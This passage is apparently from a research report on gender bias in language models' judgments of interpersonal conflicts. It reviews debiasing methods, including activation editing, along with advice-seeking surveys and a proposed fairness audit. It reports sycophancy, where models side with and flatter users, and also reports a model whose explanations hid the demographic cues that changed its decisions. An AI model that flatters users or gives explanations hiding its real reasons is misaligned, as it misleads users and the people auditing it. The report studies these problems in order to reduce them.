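The simplest method is to tell the model to ignore gender. Tamkin and colleagues tried this with Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. In one prompt, they told the model that the person's full profile appeared only because of a technical quirk and that it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". They asked it to imagine the profile with those characteristics removed.

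The researchers compared each group's log odds of a favourable decision with those of a 60-year-old white man. Their two best instructions reduced the average difference to about 0.15, a difference that would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 54%. That average also covers age and race, so it doesn't show how much of the gender gap remained. The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the instructions did not make the model answer every question the same way.

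Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this success can disappear when the task becomes more realistic. They asked models to screen job applicants and tried four instructions against bias. In simple tests, the instructions kept bias close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between demographic groups. The bias consistently favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, though the gender differences were generally smaller.

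This did not show in the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. A developer therefore can't confirm that an instruction has worked by checking that the model's explanation doesn't mention gender. An AITA post contains several hundred words of personal detail, so the realistic hiring tests are probably a better guide than the simple ones to how models would behave on AITA posts.

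#### Making the model consider both sides

Vijjini and colleagues tried to improve moral verdicts without mentioning gender. Their SocialGaze prompts make a model set out what each side did before it gives a verdict, an idea that came partly from the way courts hear both sides.

This made GPT-3.5 agree much more closely with the forum. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both verdicts equal weight, rose from 51.8 to 63.0. It found the narrator at fault in 50.8% of stories without the extra steps and in 24.0% with them, while the forum did so in 15.9%. Two smaller models improved by about five or six points, and Llama 2 13B barely changed.

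All four models still blamed male narrators more often than female ones in the swapped stories, and Vijjini and colleagues concluded that the biases resembled those under ordinary prompting. A model can become less harsh overall and still be harsher on men than on women. The bias may also affect the lists of what each person did, for instance if the model describes the same remark as firm from one person and cruel from another.

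Si and colleagues found that asking for longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the gap in advice. In the triage experiment, step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with human ratings and made four of them more likely to change their rating when the patient's gender changed.

### Removing gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent each word or part of a word as it reads a text. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so one can measure how far an activation points towards "male" or "female" and change only that part.

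To find the gender direction, the researchers had the model read texts about men and texts about women, calculated the average activation for each, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result so that unusually variable numbers wouldn't dominate. They then found the midpoint between the male and female averages along this direction. Whenever the model read a new text, they moved each activation to that midpoint:

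v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The original activation is v, the direction is u (of length 1), and b is the midpoint. The product v · u measures how far v lies along u. If texts about men averaged 4 and texts about women averaged −2, the midpoint would be 1, and an activation at 3.5 would move to 1. The parts of the activation at right angles to u would stay the same. The researchers made this change for every piece of text at every layer of the model, and did the same for race.

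In the realistic hiring tests, this method usually reduced the difference in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from short artificial examples but worked on real résumés. The method also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which masking names would not have removed.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder version that set the gender component to zero made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers. The method also requires access to a model's internal activations, so a company that only pays to use another developer's chatbot can't apply it.

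A résumé describes one person, but most AITA stories involve at least two. In a quarrel between a man and a woman, "he" and "she" help the model keep track of who did what. Removing the difference between the two pronouns might equalise the verdicts partly by making the model confuse the two people. Researchers who try this method on blame should also test whether the edited model can still identify who broke the promise or started the shouting.

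## What follows for systems that advise people about conflicts?

Companies that offer chatbots for advice should test whether the whole reply, not just the verdict, changes with the gender of either person in a conflict. Chatbots often side with the user, so a gender gap may show mainly in what they say about the other person. In experiments, replies that took the user's side made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Those experiments did not vary anyone's gender, so they don't show how gendered blame affects the people who read it.

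### How often people ask

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, though not necessarily about conflicts.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which asked more directly about conflicts, found that 27% of adult internet users in the United States had recently used AI for a social, emotional or personal purpose, including simply for amusement. Of that group, 53% turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 29% had discussed problems in their personal relationships and 26% problems in their work relationships. The first two figures correspond to about 14% and 8% of all adult internet users.

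Other surveys asked about emotional support, which overlaps only partly with advice about a quarrel. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still about 48 million a day. The number of messages about conflicts could be higher, since a request to draft a reply to an angry sister might count as writing.

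Claude's users show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled conversations from about 639,000 users and classified roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Relationships were the main topic in 12% of those, or about 0.7% of the sample. The surveys and the message counts are compatible, because a survey includes anyone who asks about a partner even once a year, though such questions make up a tiny share of that person's messages.

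### Advice, mediation, moderation and decisions

When someone asks for private advice, the model gets only one side of the story. The other person can't correct it and will usually never see the reply. The evidence of a gender gap applies best to this situation, because the Reddit stories and the posts in GAMA-Bench resemble it more than any other.

A model acting as a mediator hears from both people and has no single user to agree with, so a preference for one gender could directly affect whose side it takes. In the closest test, a set of marital disagreements by Levy and colleagues, every model sided with women more often. However, those disagreements were only a few sentences long, and real couples would supply far more detail.

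Content moderation applies one rule to many people who did not ask for an opinion. If the effect of the counter-party's gender carried over to moderation, a platform would remove an insult to a woman more readily than the same insult to a man. Results from stories about quarrels can't show whether this happens, so a platform would have to test its own system on its own comments.

The stakes are different when the user has power over the person the model blames, as when a manager asks who started a dispute between two employees or a parent asks which child was in the wrong. Sharma and colleagues do not regard model verdicts as appropriate substitutes for human or institutional decisions.

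### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 AITA posts in which the forum had judged the narrator to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the narrator's actions in 51% of cases.

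Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, found the same tendency in plain verdicts. The majority verdict of five models on popular AITA posts cleared 36% of the narrators whom people had blamed, but blamed only 10% of those whom people had cleared. The models may have seen some of these threads in training, which would, if anything, have brought their verdicts closer to the forum's. The 36% may be lower than the 51% because Li and colleagues told the models to act as impartial evaluators, although the two studies also used different models and posts.

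Claude was more sycophantic about relationships than about most other subjects. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all requests for guidance. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Another model scored the conversations, so these rates are approximate.

A model that rarely blames users can't show much of a gender gap in its verdicts, but it can still describe the other person differently. It could tell two users that they did nothing wrong, while telling one that her boyfriend is controlling and the other that his girlfriend is probably overwhelmed. There is some evidence for such a difference. Even when GPT-5 mini cleared a male narrator in both versions of a story, it rated the other person as slightly more reasonable when that person was a woman. Sharma and colleagues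 asked for these ratings separately, so the difference might not appear in ordinary replies.

Sycophancy may depend on the narrator's gender. The narrators in GAMA-Bench had all clearly behaved badly, but GPT-5.4 shifted blame onto the partner about three times as often when replying to women as when replying to men.

Training a model to disagree more could therefore create or widen a gender gap. Suppose a model wrongly sides with half of the men and half of the women who ask it for advice, and new training lowers those rates to 20% for men and 40% for women. Its average rate of sycophancy has fallen from 50% to 30%, but men now get honest criticism more often than women. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic about relationships as its predecessor in a stress test. Anthropic breaks down its published figures by topic rather than by the user's gender, so they don't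 show whether men and women benefited equally.

### Does the advice change what people think?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the narrator of a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator. They read a reply that either endorsed the narrator's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how much they felt they were in the right. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives.

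| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" after a sycophantic reply | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The live chat, which is the best guide to ordinary use, showed smaller effects, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. Participants reported what they intended to do, and many may not have followed through.

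Neither a neutral tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated significantly changed these effects. However, sycophantic replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. Advertising a chatbot as an impartial judge could therefore increase the harm done by any bias in its replies. Users are also unlikely to complain, since participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them as better.

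GPT-5.4 gave women blame-shifting replies in 22 more conversations per 100 than it gave men. If each such reply reduced willingness to make amends by 10%, a rough guess is that the model would lower women's average willingness by about 2% more than men's. That is probably an overestimate, because some of those replies only divided the blame equally, which is weaker than endorsing what the user did. The average difference is small because most replies would not differ, but the effect on a particular couple could be larger.

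An experiment could test whether biased advice changes readers' own judgments of men and women or whether readers discount it. Researchers would give participants a story about a man or a woman and a reply of varying harshness, then ask whom they blame.

### Who could be harmed

A man who gets a harsher reply than a woman would have may apologise for something that wasn't his fault, or stop asking for advice. In the Elon University survey, 17% of the people who used AI for personal purposes said they sometimes or often felt judged afterwards, though that figure covers every subject they discussed.

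Lenient advice can harm the women who receive it. If a model tells a woman who has read her boyfriend's messages that her anxiety was understandable, she may never learn how the intrusion affected him. The models that Sharma and colleagues tested also rated female counter-parties as having less control over the conflict. If a model took the same view of a female user, it might leave out things she could do to improve her situation.

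The risk is greatest in abusive relationships. The models that Prama and colleagues tested recognised abuse of men somewhat less often when the partner was a woman than when the partner was a man. An advice system might therefore miss that a man's girlfriend is abusing him and tell him that she is under stress.

A preference for women doesn't reliably protect abused women either. If a controlling man describes his partner's complaints as hysterical, a sycophantic model may accept his version, and she isn't there to dispute it. An abused woman may also blame herself. One respondent to the Elon survey described asking a chatbot about a relationship, "how to fix it and what did I do wrong". Cheng and colleagues classify a model's response as sycophantic if it reassures a user who admits wrongdoing. That is sensible for most quarrels, but when the user is a victim of abuse, the reassurance may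 be correct. Developers who train models to reassure people less should check that victims don't lose support they need.

### What rules and laws require

Anthropic says that Claude should not give very confident verdicts on one-sided accounts, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants the model to behave, also asks for honest guidance that respects the user's autonomy. These rules would limit the damage from a gender gap, because a cautious reply leaves less room for blame. But they don't guarantee equal treatment, because a model could follow the rule against overconfidence more carefully when the absent partner was a woman.

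Discrimination law applies most clearly to decisions. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat workers differently because of their sex, including in discipline and dismissal. If an employer punished a man because a model judged him more harshly than it would have judged a woman, the employer would have difficulty defending the decision by blaming the software. Britain's Equality Act also covers services to the public, which could include a chatbot. It is harder to say whether a slightly harsher tone in private advice would be unlawful, and a user who sees only one reply would have little chance of proving discrimination.

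### An audit that a company could run

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that advises people about relationships and wants to know whether it treats men and women equally. It first needs enough stories. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number is:

stories needed = 7.85 × flip rate ÷ (net effect)²

For GPT-5 mini, changing the counter-party's gender changed 12% of verdicts, with a net effect of 8.1 percentage points. Detecting that effect takes 7.85 × 0.12 ÷ 0.081², or about 140 stories. Changing the narrator's gender changed 9.4% of verdicts, but the net effect was only 1.6 points, so detecting it takes about 2,900 stories. A company that tested 200 stories would probably find the first effect and miss the second. With 3,000 stories, it could expect to find both. For a model with more random flips, such as Qwen-32B,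 detecting the narrator effect would take about 12,000 stories. Results for a single topic, such as housework, require a separate sample.

The stories should resemble what users ask about. In about half of them, people should have blamed the narrator, because a lenient model will clear nearly all the other narrators whatever the genders involved. Among the posts where Llama-70B switched to blaming the narrator when the counter-party became a woman, the forum had blamed 44% of narrators, compared with 17% among posts where the verdict never changed. The company can later weight the results to match its users' mix of conflicts. It should also decide in advance which stories to exclude because swapping genders would change a relevant fact.

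The company should screen gender-neutral posts for realism and near-duplicates and then insert the genders mechanically, as Si and colleagues did. Unlike them, it should vary the two people's genders independently, which gives four versions of each story. Each version should state both genders plainly, because crowd workers' majority answers matched the intended gender only 88% of the time when Sharma and colleagues checked 50 of their rewrites.

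The company should test with the instructions and settings that its customers get, and start a new conversation for each story. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran most of their models three times on every post. Doing the same here would produce 36,000 replies and show how often the answer changes when the story stays the same. In a smaller set of conversations, the user should object to the reply in a second message, because Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The company should also test every language it offers. When Li and colleagues translated their posts into Chinese, DeepSeek and Qwen became much more likely to excuse narrators whom people had blamed.

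**The scores.** A verdict alone would hide too much, so each reply needs several scores.

| What to score | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The narrator's fault, from 0 to 100 | Differences between users whom the chatbot clears |
| The other person's fault and motives | Harsher or kinder descriptions of an absent man or woman |
| Advice to apologise, talk or leave | Whether the gap would change what users do |
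| Whether the reply recognises possible abuse | Victims whom the chatbot overlooks |

A second model can do most of the scoring, but words such as "boyfriend" should be masked in the replies it scores, to reduce the effect of its own bias. People should check a random sample of the replies with the same words masked.

The company should calculate the effect of the narrator's gender and the effect of the other person's gender separately. For yes-or-no scores, it can report the flip rate, the net effect in points and McNemar's test. For ratings, it can report the average difference between versions. It should include a margin of error with each figure.

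A gap in the chatbot's replies is reason enough to fix it, whether or not people have the same gap. The company needs human verdicts only if it wants to know whether the model exaggerates people's bias. In that case, each reader should judge one version of a story, and the model should answer the same short question in a separate run. With 3,100 human verdicts on each version and 3,000 stories, the margin of error would be about two points for people's gap, 1.2 for the model's, and 2.4 for the difference between them. If the model's gap were eight points, it would be amplifying the bias if people's gap were four, but the result would be inconclusive if people's gap were six.

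The company should set the largest gap it will accept before it sees the results, and repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or its instructions. Bolzoni and Capraro recommend continual audits across vendors because the models they tested differed so much.
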